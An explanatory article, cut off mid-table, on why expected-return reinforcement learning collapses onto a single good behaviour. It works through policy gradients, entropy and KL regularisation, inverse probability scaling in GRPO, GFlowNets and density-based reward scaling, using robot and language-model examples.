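# Why expected-return reinforcement learning tends to collapse onto one behaviour, and whether entropy bonuses fix it

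## Expected return, policies and what it means to hold several good strategies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the average reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Many reinforcement learning tasks have more than one good solution. For example, a theorem may have both an algebraic and a geometric proof, and several different molecules may block the same protein. Trained programs still tend to settle on one solution and drop the rest, which researchers call mode collapse.

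A robot faces a wall with a charger directly behind it, and the route round either end takes ten steps. A collapsed robot goes left at least 99 times in 100, while an uncollapsed one goes left about half the time and right the other half. Both reach the charger in ten steps on every trip, so their scores are identical. Their scores would differ if a crate blocked the left route, because the collapsed robot almost always goes that way.

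Each route is a mode, a cluster of good behaviour separated from other such clusters by worse behaviour (here, walking into the wall). A policy collapses when it concentrates its probability on one mode even though others earn the same or nearly the same reward.

### The basic quantities

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each action a in each situation, or state, s:

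π(a|s) = probability of action a in state s

For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an episode ends when the answer is finished.

The return is the total reward of one episode, where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With γ below 1, a ten-step route to the charger is worth more than a twelve-step route.

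The expected return is the average of G over all the chance involved, in the policy and in the world:

J(π) = E[G]

Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J. Often the reward comes only at the end and depends only on the outcome o, such as a finished molecule or a final answer. For such tasks, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) writes J as the sum over outcomes of p(o)·r(o), where p(o) is the probability of outcome o and r(o) is its reward.

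Most policies with a finite list of actions are softmax policies. The network computes an adjustable score θ(s,a), or logit, for each action, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores:

π(a|s) = exp θ(s,a) / Σ_b exp θ(s,b)

A softmax policy with equal logits for left and right chooses each half the time, and raising left's logit by 4.6 makes it choose left 99% of the time. No finite difference in logits makes an action's probability exactly zero, so a collapsed softmax policy still gives its other options some probability but almost never samples them.

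The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's current average in that state:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected return after taking action a and then following the policy, and V is the expected return from following the policy throughout. Suppose that, early in training, the robot goes left 40% of the time, right 40%, and into a dead end 20%, and reaching the charger is worth 1, so V is 0.8. Left and right each have an advantage of 0.2, and the dead end has an advantage of −0.8.

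The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of the network's parameters raises J fastest. Up to a constant factor, it is

∇J = E[A(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)]

Training makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. In their theory tutorial, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) give the gradient for a softmax policy with a separate logit for every state and action. The gradient for each logit is proportional to π(a|s)·A(s,a), the action's probability times its advantage. For the robot at the wall, this product is 0.08 for left, 0.08 for right and −0.16 for the dead end.

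### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s)

With natural logarithms, a 50/50 choice has an entropy of 0.693, a 99/1 choice has 0.056, and a certain choice has zero. The exponential of the entropy is easier to read because it gives the effective number of options, which is 2 for the 50/50 choice and 1.06 for the 99/1 choice.

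In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) trace the use of entropy in reinforcement learning to work from 1991 and say its purpose is to keep policies from becoming deterministic too quickly. An entropy bonus rewards randomness only in the current choice, with a weight α called the temperature. The maximum-entropy objective instead adds the entropy of all future choices to the return, so a policy also gains by reaching states where it can stay random.

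The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from a reference policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_a π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they agree. A 99/1 policy has a divergence of 0.637 from a 50/50 reference, but swapping the two gives 1.61, so the order matters. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) notes that language-model training almost universally puts the trained policy first. The penalty is β times this divergence, with the model before training as the reference.

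Entropy bonuses and KL penalties are closely related. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the negative KL divergence of the policy π from the reference π₀ equals the entropy of π plus the average of log π₀ under π. If the reference is uniform, that average is constant, so a KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus. If the reference is a pretrained language model, the penalty also pulls the policy towards outputs that were already likely under that model.

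### Three kinds of variety

All of these formulas apply to any distribution, and much confusion comes from applying them to different distributions. Action randomness is the entropy of single choices, usually averaged over steps. Path variety is the spread over whole sequences of actions, and outcome variety is the spread over end results.

Suppose the robot starts on an open tiled floor with one charger four tiles east and four north, and an equally good one four tiles west and four south. Under a wandering policy, the robot always heads for the north-east charger, but tosses a fair coin to choose between east and north whenever both moves bring it closer. Under a one-toss policy, it tosses a coin only once, to choose whether its first step is east or west, and then follows a fixed path to the charger on that side.

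| | Action randomness (average per step) | Path variety | Outcome variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering policy | 0.50 | 4.03 | 0 |
| One-toss policy | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The wandering policy takes 70 different shortest paths, equivalent to about 56 equally likely ones, but they all lead to the same charger. The one-toss policy uses both chargers, with less than a fifth of the wandering policy's action randomness. An engineer who logged only the average entropy per step would wrongly rank the wandering policy as more diverse in strategy.

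Language models show the same split. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) sampled 32 responses per question on mathematics benchmarks from models before and after reinforcement learning. In ProRL, a long training run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while entropy over final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In a larger model, DAPO-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. These figures do not prove that the models lost anything of value, because accuracy rose in both, and a perfect model would have no answer entropy on a question with a single right answer.

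For such questions, the variety worth tracking is among the correct solutions. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, therefore group correct, validly reasoned solutions by their core strategy. They call the exponential of the entropy over those groups the effective number of modes, and they define collapse as a substantial fall in that number. Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones also lowers the total entropy, as does settling on one wording of the same argument, but both are ordinary learning.

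### Why collapse costs nothing in expected return

In a fully observed decision problem, where the agent sees everything about the state that matters, at least one deterministic policy is best from every state at once. Chi and colleagues give this as a standard fact, and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) credits it to Bellman and Dreyfus in 1959. The reason is short. The value of a random choice is a weighted average of the values of its options, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. Anyone can therefore replace the random choice in each state by the best single action and lose nothing. (Full observation matters here. An agent without memory that cannot tell two places apart may do better by choosing at random than by any fixed rule.)

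So a robot that always goes left is optimal, and so is one that goes left half the time, because the theorem guarantees an optimal deterministic policy but doesn't rule out optimal random ones. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) makes the same point for tasks where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. A policy that always gives the same correct answer, one that chooses evenly among all correct answers, and any blend of the two all have an expected reward of exactly 1.

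Exact ties like this are rarer outside such tasks. If the right-hand route took eleven steps, an even split would add half a step per trip on average compared with always going left. The collapsed policy would then have a slightly higher expected return, and anyone who wanted variety would have to accept a lower return.

### When variety is worth having

One reason to hold several good strategies is that people often draw many samples from the same model and keep the best. Suppose one method solves half of a set of problems, another method solves the other half, and the model cannot tell in advance which applies. A model that always uses the first method solves 50% of the problems, whether it gets one attempt or ten. A model that picks a method at random for each attempt also solves 50% with one attempt, but 99.9% with ten. The usual measure is Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least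 one of K sampled answers is correct.

Reversals of this kind occur in real models. On a leg-counting puzzle, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL answered 28% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 4% for the model it started from. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. However, Pass@K measures variety only indirectly, because it records whether at least one of K attempts is correct. A model can lose four of its five good methods for a question and still get the same score.

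A second reason to keep several strategies is that conditions can change, and the crate on the left-hand route is the simplest example. Lochab and colleagues prove more generally that if up to s of m correct answers stop working, a policy spread evenly over them keeps at least (m − s)/m of its successes in the worst case, and no other split guarantees as much. With ten answers and three failures, the even policy keeps 70% of its successes, while a policy that had collapsed onto one of the three keeps none. If the failures are random, the collapsed policy also keeps 70% on average, but in any one case it keeps either all of its successes or none. Variety helps more when the agent can try again. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* adds that a robot that has learned all the ways to move forward is a good starting point for later training in running or bounding.

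Sinha and colleagues list molecular discovery and program synthesis among the tasks where the aim is to cover many high-quality outcomes. In drug discovery, the training score is a stand-in for laboratory tests, and some high-scoring molecules will fail those tests. A hundred near-copies of one molecule are likely to fail together, so a chemist needs candidates that differ from one another.

A different difficulty arises when agents play with unfamiliar partners. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) studies cooperative teams whose members see only part of the situation, and uses a game with three actions. Two players earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. Each team trained together settles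 on the first or the second action and scores 2 when its members play each other (self-play). When members of many such teams are mixed, the average score (cross-play) drops to 0, less than the 1 guaranteed by the third action. The score drops because separate training runs settle on different actions, and more randomness within each team does not necessarily fix this.

### The competing positions

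Researchers disagree about what causes collapse and whether entropy bonuses fix it. Sinha and colleagues blame expected return itself, because already frequent outcomes receive larger updates. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had earlier called collapse unavoidable for language models under plain reward maximisation. Lochab and colleagues reply that the objective values all correct answers equally, and that chance in sampling and the update rule determine which one the policy collapses onto.

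Advocates of maximum-entropy learning, above all in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), want to change the objective so that it also rewards randomness. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) lists three benefits from this literature: better exploration, easier optimisation and more robustness to disturbance. However, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that, under common settings, the policy that maximises the regularised objective is itself concentrated, so even perfect training would end in collapse. Yu and colleagues object that total entropy is the wrong quantity to track, since it may come from failed attempts or from rewordings of one strategy. A further objection is that a policy network whose action distribution has a single peak cannot favour two separate good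 actions, whatever the temperature.

For teams, Forkel and colleagues prove that a strong enough entropy bonus leads every training run to the same symmetric policy, so separately trained partners are compatible. The opposing argument is that agents who randomise independently cannot maintain two conventions at once, because their choices will sometimes clash.

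## The view that expected return itself causes collapse

In a paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Sinha and colleagues argue that expected return itself causes collapse. They say that even with perfect exploration and no noise in its training, a policy would still drop most of the good outcomes it had found. Engineers usually blame collapse on weak exploration or a badly tuned penalty.

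### How a small lead grows

The argument starts with a one-step problem, called a bandit, that isolates the effect of the objective. The policy directly picks one of K outcomes, receives that outcome's reward, and the episode ends. There are no states to explore and no long sequences of actions to assign credit across, and a softmax policy gives every outcome some probability from the start. If the policy still collapses, poor exploration cannot be the reason.

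Each outcome i has a reward r_i and a logit z_i, and its probability p_i is proportional to exp z_i. The expected return is J = Σ_k p_k r_k. Training follows the gradient of J in infinitely small steps, which mathematicians call gradient flow. Raising one logit makes that outcome more likely and shrinks all the others in proportion to their size:

∂p_k/∂z_i = p_k(1[k = i] − p_i)

The term 1[k = i] equals 1 when k and i are the same outcome and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by r_k and summing over all outcomes gives the speed at which the logit moves:

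dz_i/dt = p_i r_i − p_i Σ_k p_k r_k = p_i a_i

Here a_i is the outcome's advantage, r_i minus the policy's average reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two softmax probabilities is the difference between their logits, so

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Sinha and colleagues prove this as a theorem. Suppose the robot at the wall goes left 50% of the time, right 30%, and into the dead end 20%. As in the earlier example, the average reward is 0.8 and both good routes have an advantage of 0.2. But the update multiplies each advantage by the route's current probability, so left's logit rises at a rate of 0.10 and right's at only 0.06. Left's lead over right therefore grows, even though the two routes are equally good.

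As the left route becomes more frequent, it receives a larger share of the update, which makes it more frequent still. If training continues from 50/30/20 by the equation above, left has 78% and right 21% by the time the dead end has fallen to 1%. By the time the dead end has fallen to 0.04%, left has 93%.

A result in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), which analyses the same gradient flow, shows why right never catches up. It replaces each logit by v_i = exp(−z_i), a number that is small for likely outcomes, and finds that the speed of v_i depends only on the outcome's reward, the average reward and a factor common to all outcomes. Two outcomes with equal rewards therefore keep a constant gap between their v's. In the robot's case, training drives left's v towards zero while right's stays above the gap, so the ratio of left to right grows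 without limit. (Lochab and colleagues accept that frequent answers pull ahead but blame sampling and the update rule, and so dispute that expected return makes collapse inevitable.)

For a time, an outcome that starts out more probable can even be reinforced faster than a better one. Suppose a policy produces an outcome with reward 0.9 on 60% of attempts, one with reward 1 on 10%, and outcomes with reward 0 on the rest. The average reward is 0.64, so the logit of the 0.9 outcome rises at a rate of 0.156, and that of the best outcome at 0.036.

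### Why more exploration would not help

Exploration helps a policy find outcomes, but the loop can still make it drop outcomes it has already found. The robot constantly samples both routes and still drifts towards the left one. In one of the paper's experiments, a policy with an entropy bonus found two equally rewarded outcomes early on, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7, and later dropped the one with 7.

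Sinha and colleagues argue that entropy bonuses and KL penalties counteract the collapse but leave the multiplier p_i unchanged. An engineer therefore has to find a weight for the bonus or penalty that offsets the multiplier without overwhelming the reward. They think this is why language models often lose variety late in training, even after careful tuning.

The paper overstates this point by saying that the equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties, because the equation describes only the part of the update that comes from reward. In the bandit, a constant entropy bonus of any size would eventually bring two equally good outcomes back to equal probability, so it would do more than delay collapse. The argument is stronger for real training runs, where the bonus is usually small and applies to single actions instead of outcomes.

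### Dividing the reward by the probability

If the multiplier is the problem, the obvious remedy is to cancel it. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, a method they call inverse probability scaling:

r̃(o) = r(o) / p(o)

At each update they treat the divisor as a fixed number, so no gradient passes through it. The expected scaled reward is Σ p(o)·r(o)/p(o). If the gradient also passed through the divisor, the two p's would cancel, leaving the sum of all rewards. That sum is constant, so the policy would learn nothing.

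With the divisor fixed, the gradient is

Σ_o [r(o)/p(o)] ∇p(o) = Σ_o r(o) ∇log p(o)

The right-hand side is the gradient of Σ r(o) log p(o), so the method maximises that sum instead of the expected return, Σ r(o) p(o). Moving one percentage point of probability between two equally good outcomes doesn't change expected return. With the logarithm, however, raising an outcome's probability from 1% to 2% adds as much to the sum as raising it from 40% to 80%, and letting a rewarded outcome's probability fall to zero sends the sum to minus infinity.

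At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another must bring no gain. That requires r(o)/p(o) to be the same for every rewarded outcome, which gives

p*(o) = r(o) / Σ_k r(k)

Each outcome's probability is then proportional to its reward, so the robot goes left 50% of the time, right 50% of the time, and never to the dead end. Each logit now changes at the rate r_i − p_i R, where R is the sum of all rewards. Starting from 50% left, 30% right and 20% dead end, left's logit doesn't change, right's rises at 0.4 and the dead end's falls at 0.4. Sinha and colleagues prove that, in the bandit with exact gradients, the policy converges to p* from any starting point, provided no reward is negative and at least one is positive.

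Maximising Σ r(o) log p(o) is equivalent to minimising KL(p* ‖ p), the KL divergence from the target distribution p* to the policy p. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also starts from KL divergence and reaches a similar remedy. It argues that ordinary policy gradients correspond to KL(p ‖ p*), under which a policy can miss modes with little penalty. It instead trains language models to minimise an approximation of KL(p* ‖ p) within each group of sampled answers.

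*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same logarithm for a different purpose. Their method divides by the total probability of answering a question correctly, which gives hard questions more weight in training. It scales all the correct ways of answering a question by the same factor, so it does not make their probabilities more equal.

### Generative flow networks

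The idea of sampling outcomes in proportion to reward is older. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) proposed it for drug discovery in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, and called their models generative flow networks, or GFlowNets.

The method models probability as water flowing through a network of pipes. Water enters at the start state, each action is a pipe to another state, and each finished molecule x is a drain through which an amount R(x), its reward, leaves. At every state in between, inflow must equal outflow. A neural network learns the flow through each pipe by reducing the difference between inflow and outflow. A policy that chooses actions in proportion to their flow then produces molecule x with probability R(x) divided by the sum of all rewards.

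Several sequences of actions can build the same object. For example, a program can build a molecule by adding its parts in many different orders. Bengio and colleagues prove that methods which treat each order as a separate object produce an object x with probability proportional to n(x)·R(x), where n(x) is the number of orders and R(x) is the reward. These methods would favour large molecules, which can be built in far more orders than small ones. GFlowNets avoid this by adding up the inflow from every preceding state. Inverse probability scaling avoids it too, because the probability of an outcome already includes every path that leads to it.

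Bengio and colleagues compared GFlowNets with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for maximising expected return. Among the 1,000 best molecules from each method, average pairwise similarity was 0.44 for the GFlowNet and 0.62 for PPO, on a scale where 1 means identical. On a grid with many equally good corners, PPO found every mode only with an entropy weight of 0.5, far above the usual setting, and it took much longer than the GFlowNet. Inverse probability scaling has the same target as the GFlowNet but doesn't need a new training loss, so engineers can add it to an existing training program with a few lines of code.

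### Counting outcomes within a group

The exact probability that a language model gives a particular final answer is unknown, because it is a sum over every text that ends in that answer. Sinha and colleagues estimate this probability within Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm widely used to train language models on reasoning. For each question, GRPO samples a group of G answers and gives each one a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

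The modified version, IPS-GRPO, adds one step before the advantages. It counts how often each outcome occurs in the group, takes that share p̂(o) as the outcome's probability, and divides the reward by it:

r̃(o) = r(o) / max(p̂(o), ε)

The floor ε keeps rare outcomes from receiving enormous rewards.

Suppose a group of 16 answers contains eight copies of valid answer A, two copies of valid answer B and six invalid answers, and ε is 0.1. Ordinary GRPO gives every copy of A and B the same positive advantage, so A receives four times as much total reinforcement as B. IPS-GRPO scales the reward of each A to 2 and of each B to 8. The average reward in the group is 2, so each A has zero advantage, each B has a positive advantage and each invalid answer has a negative advantage. The update moves probability from invalid answers to B and neither reinforces nor penalises A.

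The count is noisy, and a valid answer C that is absent from all 16 samples receives no direct encouragement. *ReCo* (2026) avoids part of the noise by dividing by the number of copies of each response the model is expected to produce, instead of the observed count. This works for whole responses, because a language model can compute their probability, but two differently worded responses may reach the same outcome.

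Counting also limits the method to algorithms that learn directly from sampled rewards. PPO, by contrast, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict returns, and bases its updates on those predictions. Sinha and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to algorithms that use a critic and to tasks that give rewards during the episode.

### Results on grids, hypotheses and molecules

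The first test uses the kind of grid on which Bengio and colleagues had tried GFlowNets. An agent starts in one corner, increases one coordinate at a time, and receives a reward that depends on where it chooses to stop. The highest rewards lie in small regions near the corners. There are four such regions in the two-dimensional grid and 16 in the four-dimensional one. Sinha and colleagues compared IPS-GRPO with GRPO and with FlowRL, an adaptation of flow networks to language models, and gave all three an entropy bonus.

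In two dimensions, GRPO and FlowRL both put most of their probability on one corner, while IPS-GRPO covered all four corners. Its distance from the reward-proportional target was 0.003, 89% lower than the 0.028 for the other two. In four dimensions, where a group of samples covers a smaller part of the possible outcomes, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037, or 29%.

For language models they used *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions with many right answers. It has three kinds of puzzle, with every valid answer listed in advance. In the first, the model proposes a diagram of causes and effects that fits the results of some experiments. In the second, it stacks blocks to match a view from above, and in the third, it writes a logical formula that fits a set of observations. The recovery rate is the share of valid answers that appear at least once among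 the model's samples.

Chen and colleagues also explain why a concentrated model scores poorly on this measure even if nearly everything it writes is valid. Suppose a puzzle has 100 valid answers and five of them hold 95% of the probability. In 100 samples, a model like this produces at most ten different answers on average, while a model that spreads its probability evenly produces about 63.

Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, on these puzzles. The reward was 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise, and every method included a KL penalty towards the original model. The recovery rates are averages over five runs.

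| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, far bigger than the variation between runs. The puzzles are small, though. The causal diagrams have four nodes, the formulas have two variables, and no block puzzle has more than 27 valid answers. The comparison also leaves out the model before training, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from GRPO destroying variety and how much from IPS-GRPO adding it.

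The size of the improvement over GRPO depended a good deal on the settings. On the causal puzzles, Sinha and colleagues tried five group sizes and three values of the floor ε. All 15 combinations beat GRPO's 16.0% recovery, but their results ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%, and the table shows the best one. With groups of four, the method barely improved on GRPO. Recovery did not rise steadily with group size. With ε at 0.2, it was 43.9% for groups of 16, 25.6% for groups of 32 and 42.2% for groups of 64.

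FlowRL's poor results are surprising, since it also aims to match a distribution based on reward. *GFlowRL* (2026) offers a possible reason. FlowRL has to learn a normalising constant, roughly the sum of all rewards, during training. On an artificial target with three peaks, GRPO had begun to collapse onto one peak after 500 steps, a typical length for training on mathematics, while FlowRL still behaved like a version with a random constant. FlowRL may therefore fail in short runs because it learns the constant too slowly, and its scores are weak evidence against reward-proportional training in general.

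In the last test, on drug design, the policy was a small model that writes molecules as text. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein of the Covid-19 virus with drug-likeness, a limit on hydrogen-bond donors and ease of synthesis. Sinha and colleagues replaced the learning algorithm in REINVENT, an established method for such tasks, with IPS-GRPO. They counted the unique molecules that scored above a threshold within a fixed number of reward evaluations, and averaged the count over three runs.

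With a budget of 10,000 evaluations, the count rose from 5,695 to 7,371 at a threshold of 0.80 and from 418 to 1,580 at 0.85. A harder version of the task allowed only certain chemical reactions in the synthesis and had a budget of 5,000 evaluations. In that version, REINVENT found one molecule above 0.80 on average and IPS-GRPO found 1,478. Above 0.85, the counts were 0 and 20.

These gains are hard to credit to the scaling alone, because the experiment changed the learning algorithm and the reward scaling together and had no comparison with plain GRPO. Each training batch held 64 molecules. If all 64 are different, each has the same estimated probability and the scaling has no effect, so it can matter only when the policy repeats molecules within a batch. Unique molecules may also be near-copies of one another, which gives a chemist little useful variety.

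### What happens to mediocre outcomes

A reward-proportional policy gives some probability to every outcome with a positive reward. This is harmless when the reward is 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest, as in the puzzles, but it lowers the average reward when many outcomes are mediocre. Suppose ten molecules have a reward of 1 and 90 have a reward of 0.5. A reward-proportional policy draws only 18% of its samples from the ten best, and its average reward is 0.59, compared with 1 for a policy that has collapsed onto one of those ten.

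Bengio and colleagues deal with this by raising the reward to a power before training. In one molecule experiment they used the fourth power, and the sampled molecules scored higher, as expected. In the example above, the fourth power would raise the share of the ten best from 18% to 64%. The same change would work with inverse probability scaling, whose proof holds for any non-negative reward. The engineer then has to choose the power, much as a user of entropy bonuses chooses a temperature.

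### Extending the method to continuous outcomes

Counting breaks down completely when outcomes are points in space or images, because no two samples are exactly alike. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, published an extension that replaces the count with a measure of crowding. It represents each outcome i in the group as a list of numbers y_i, and adds up its closeness to every outcome in the group, itself included:

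ρ_i = Σ_j exp(−‖y_i − y_j‖² / 2h²)

The scaled reward is R_i/ρ_i. An isolated outcome has a ρ close to 1 and keeps almost all of its reward, while each of ten near-identical outcomes keeps about a tenth. The width h sets how near two outcomes must be to count as similar. The scaling has no effect on the advantages if h is so small that every outcome counts as isolated, or so large that all of them count as similar. Shekhawat and colleagues prove that dividing by the exact probability density leads to a reward-proportional target, as in the countable case, and that ρ approximates this density when h is small and the group is large enough.

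They tested the method on a square with four equally high reward peaks. The agent starts in one corner and moves up and to the right until it chooses to stop. Averaged over five runs, the share of stops at each peak was as follows.

| | Peak 1 | Peak 2 | Peak 3 | Peak 4 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.96 |
| GFlowNet | 32% | 19% | 29% | 21% | 3.44 |
| GRPO with density scaling | 25% | 25% | 26% | 24% | 4.59 |

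Density scaling split the stops between the peaks more evenly than the GFlowNet did, but it was less accurate within each peak. A policy exactly proportional to this reward would average about 3.5, so density scaling's average of 4.59 means that its samples were too concentrated near the tops. GRPO's average is higher because its collapsed policy always stops near the top of one peak, while a reward-proportional policy must also visit the slopes.

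In the other experiment, on image generation, a small language model rewrote a prompt such as "a snowman standing in the yard" 64 times, and a fixed image generator drew one picture for each version. The training reward combined the match between picture and prompt with an aesthetic score. For Qwen3-0.6B on everyday captions, density scaling raised the effective number of distinct images from 8.8 under GRPO to 13.0, and the average match with the prompt stayed at 0.24. But CADS, which only changes how the image generator samples and trains no language model, reached 12.9 with a better match of 0.26.

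A second version of the reward gave 1 to any image whose match exceeded 0.20 and 0 to all others. The effective number of images then rose from 9.5 to 20.1, while the average match fell from 0.26 to 0.22. As the theory predicts, the policy spread out over both barely acceptable and excellent images, because they received the same reward.

The result also depends on the width h, which has no natural value for images. In a separate comparison, the effective number of images was 10.0 at h = 10, 19.8 at h = 25 and 12.1 at h = 30. Shekhawat and colleagues add that the method is limited by the numerical representation of the images, since it treats two images as different only if their representations are far apart.

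## The view that expected return is indifferent and the update rule decides

Lochab and colleagues (May 2026) attribute collapse to sampling and the update rule rather than to expected return. If they are right, an engineer could keep several good outcomes by changing the update, without losing expected return.

### Why the objective has no preference

Expected return is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, so every mix of correct answers scores the same. For the robot at the wall, the expected return is the probability of left plus the probability of right. Once the two add up to 1, making the split more or less even does not change the expected return.

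The objective is just as neutral earlier in training. Adding one percentage point of probability to left raises the return as much as adding it to right. The multiplier p_i that Sinha and colleagues blame appears only in the return's gradient with respect to the logits. Because of the softmax formula, raising a logit by a fixed small amount adds more probability to a fairly likely outcome than to a rare one.

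### The four-step cycle

Lochab and colleagues describe collapse in models trained with GRPO as a cycle of four steps. The cycle starts with sampling. If the robot has a 50% chance of going left, 30% of going right and 20% of going to the dead end, a batch of ten attempts contains on average five lefts, three rights and two dead ends.

The update then sums the contributions of all the samples. In this batch, GRPO gives each left and each right an advantage of 0.5, and each dead end an advantage of −2. The five lefts together raise left's logit by 2.5 times the learning rate, while the three rights raise right's logit by only 1.5 times the learning rate.

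Left's lead therefore grows, the next batch contains more lefts, and the ratio between the two routes diverges. For two correct answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected change in one update is

E[Δ log(p₁/p₂)] = η·A⁺·K·(p₁ − p₂)

Here η is the learning rate, K the number of samples and A⁺ the advantage that all correct samples share. Apart from the constants, this is the law Sinha and colleagues derived, applied to two outcomes with equal rewards. The two papers predict the same drift and differ only in the cause they give for it.

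The cycle ends when an answer becomes rarer than about one per batch. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in fewer than 10% of batches of ten. In the other batches, the update doesn't reinforce it, and its probability usually shrinks as those of the frequent answers grow. The answer still appears occasionally, and the update can reinforce it each time, so Lochab and colleagues go slightly too far in calling this loss irreversible. But a training run of ordinary length may well end before these occasional updates make any difference.

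The process is also less persistent than the formula suggests, because A⁺ is not constant. When every sample in a batch is correct, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the update stops, so the cycle continues only while the model still makes mistakes.

Lochab and colleagues compare the cycle to a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The comparison understates the feedback in a softmax policy. In the standard urn, the colours settle at a random mixture. A softmax policy gives each outcome a weight exp(z). When outcomes are equally good, the exact gradient makes each weight grow at a rate proportional to its square, so an outcome with even a small lead takes over.

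### Collapse from an even start

To watch the cycle directly, Lochab and colleagues built a toy problem with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. The policy has one logit for each output, so its probabilities are known exactly at every step. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds for each.

| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Winner in five runs | Final entropy among correct outputs, as a share of the maximum |
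|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The initial favourite every time | 16% |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The initial favourite every time | 32% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | First output three times, second once, third once | Not given, but every run collapsed |

An entropy of 16% of the maximum is equivalent to about 1.2 equally likely answers, and 32% to about 1.4. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout. An entropy bonus in the same toy example kept the three correct outputs balanced, but stronger bonuses put more probability on the 17 wrong ones.

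The even start is the most informative case. An exact gradient would treat the three correct outputs identically and keep them equal, so only sampling noise can have separated them. Nine samples from three equally likely answers split three each less than 9% of the time. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that random initialisation or sampling noise immediately breaks exact ties. But their idealised setting has no noise, so it does not collapse from an even start.

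The toy differs considerably from language-model training. In Lochab and colleagues' runs on real models, training passed over the 10,000 problems only twice, with eight samples per problem each time. A feedback loop on a single question can hardly develop in two updates. If the same mechanism operates in those runs, it has to work through tendencies that carry over from one question to another, which the toy does not test because its logits are separate.

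### One objective, three update rules

We can test the dispute without sampling noise by training the robot with exact gradients, starting from probabilities of 50% left, 30% right and 20% dead end. If expected return alone caused the collapse, every method of maximising it should reach the same final probabilities.

The simplest method adjusts the probabilities directly, in the direction that raises the return fastest while keeping their sum at 1. Left and right gain probability at the same rate, so the difference between them stays at 20 percentage points. When the dead end's probability reaches zero, left has 60% and right has 40%.

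A second method is the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes, instead of how much the logits change. For a softmax policy it has a very simple form, as Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, point out. It adds the learning rate times the reward to each logit:

z_i ← z_i + η·r_i

This is also an instance of mirror descent with KL divergence as the measure of distance. Left and right have the same reward, so their logits rise by the same amount and the ratio of their probabilities stays at 5:3. The policy ends at 62.5% left and 37.5% right.

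The third method is the ordinary softmax gradient, the one Sinha and colleagues analyse. The average reward is 1 − p₃, where p₃ is the probability of the dead end, so the logits move at the rates

dz₁/dt = p₁p₃, dz₂/dt = p₂p₃, dz₃/dt = −p₃(p₁ + p₂)

These add up to zero, so the sum of the logits never changes. As the previous section showed, the gap between exp(−z₂) and exp(−z₁) is constant too. Each logit starts at the logarithm of its probability, so the gap is 1/0.3 − 1/0.5 = 1.33.

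The two constants determine the whole path, and integrating along it gives the time, measured as the learning rate times the number of updates.

| Training time | Left | Right | Dead end | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.8 |
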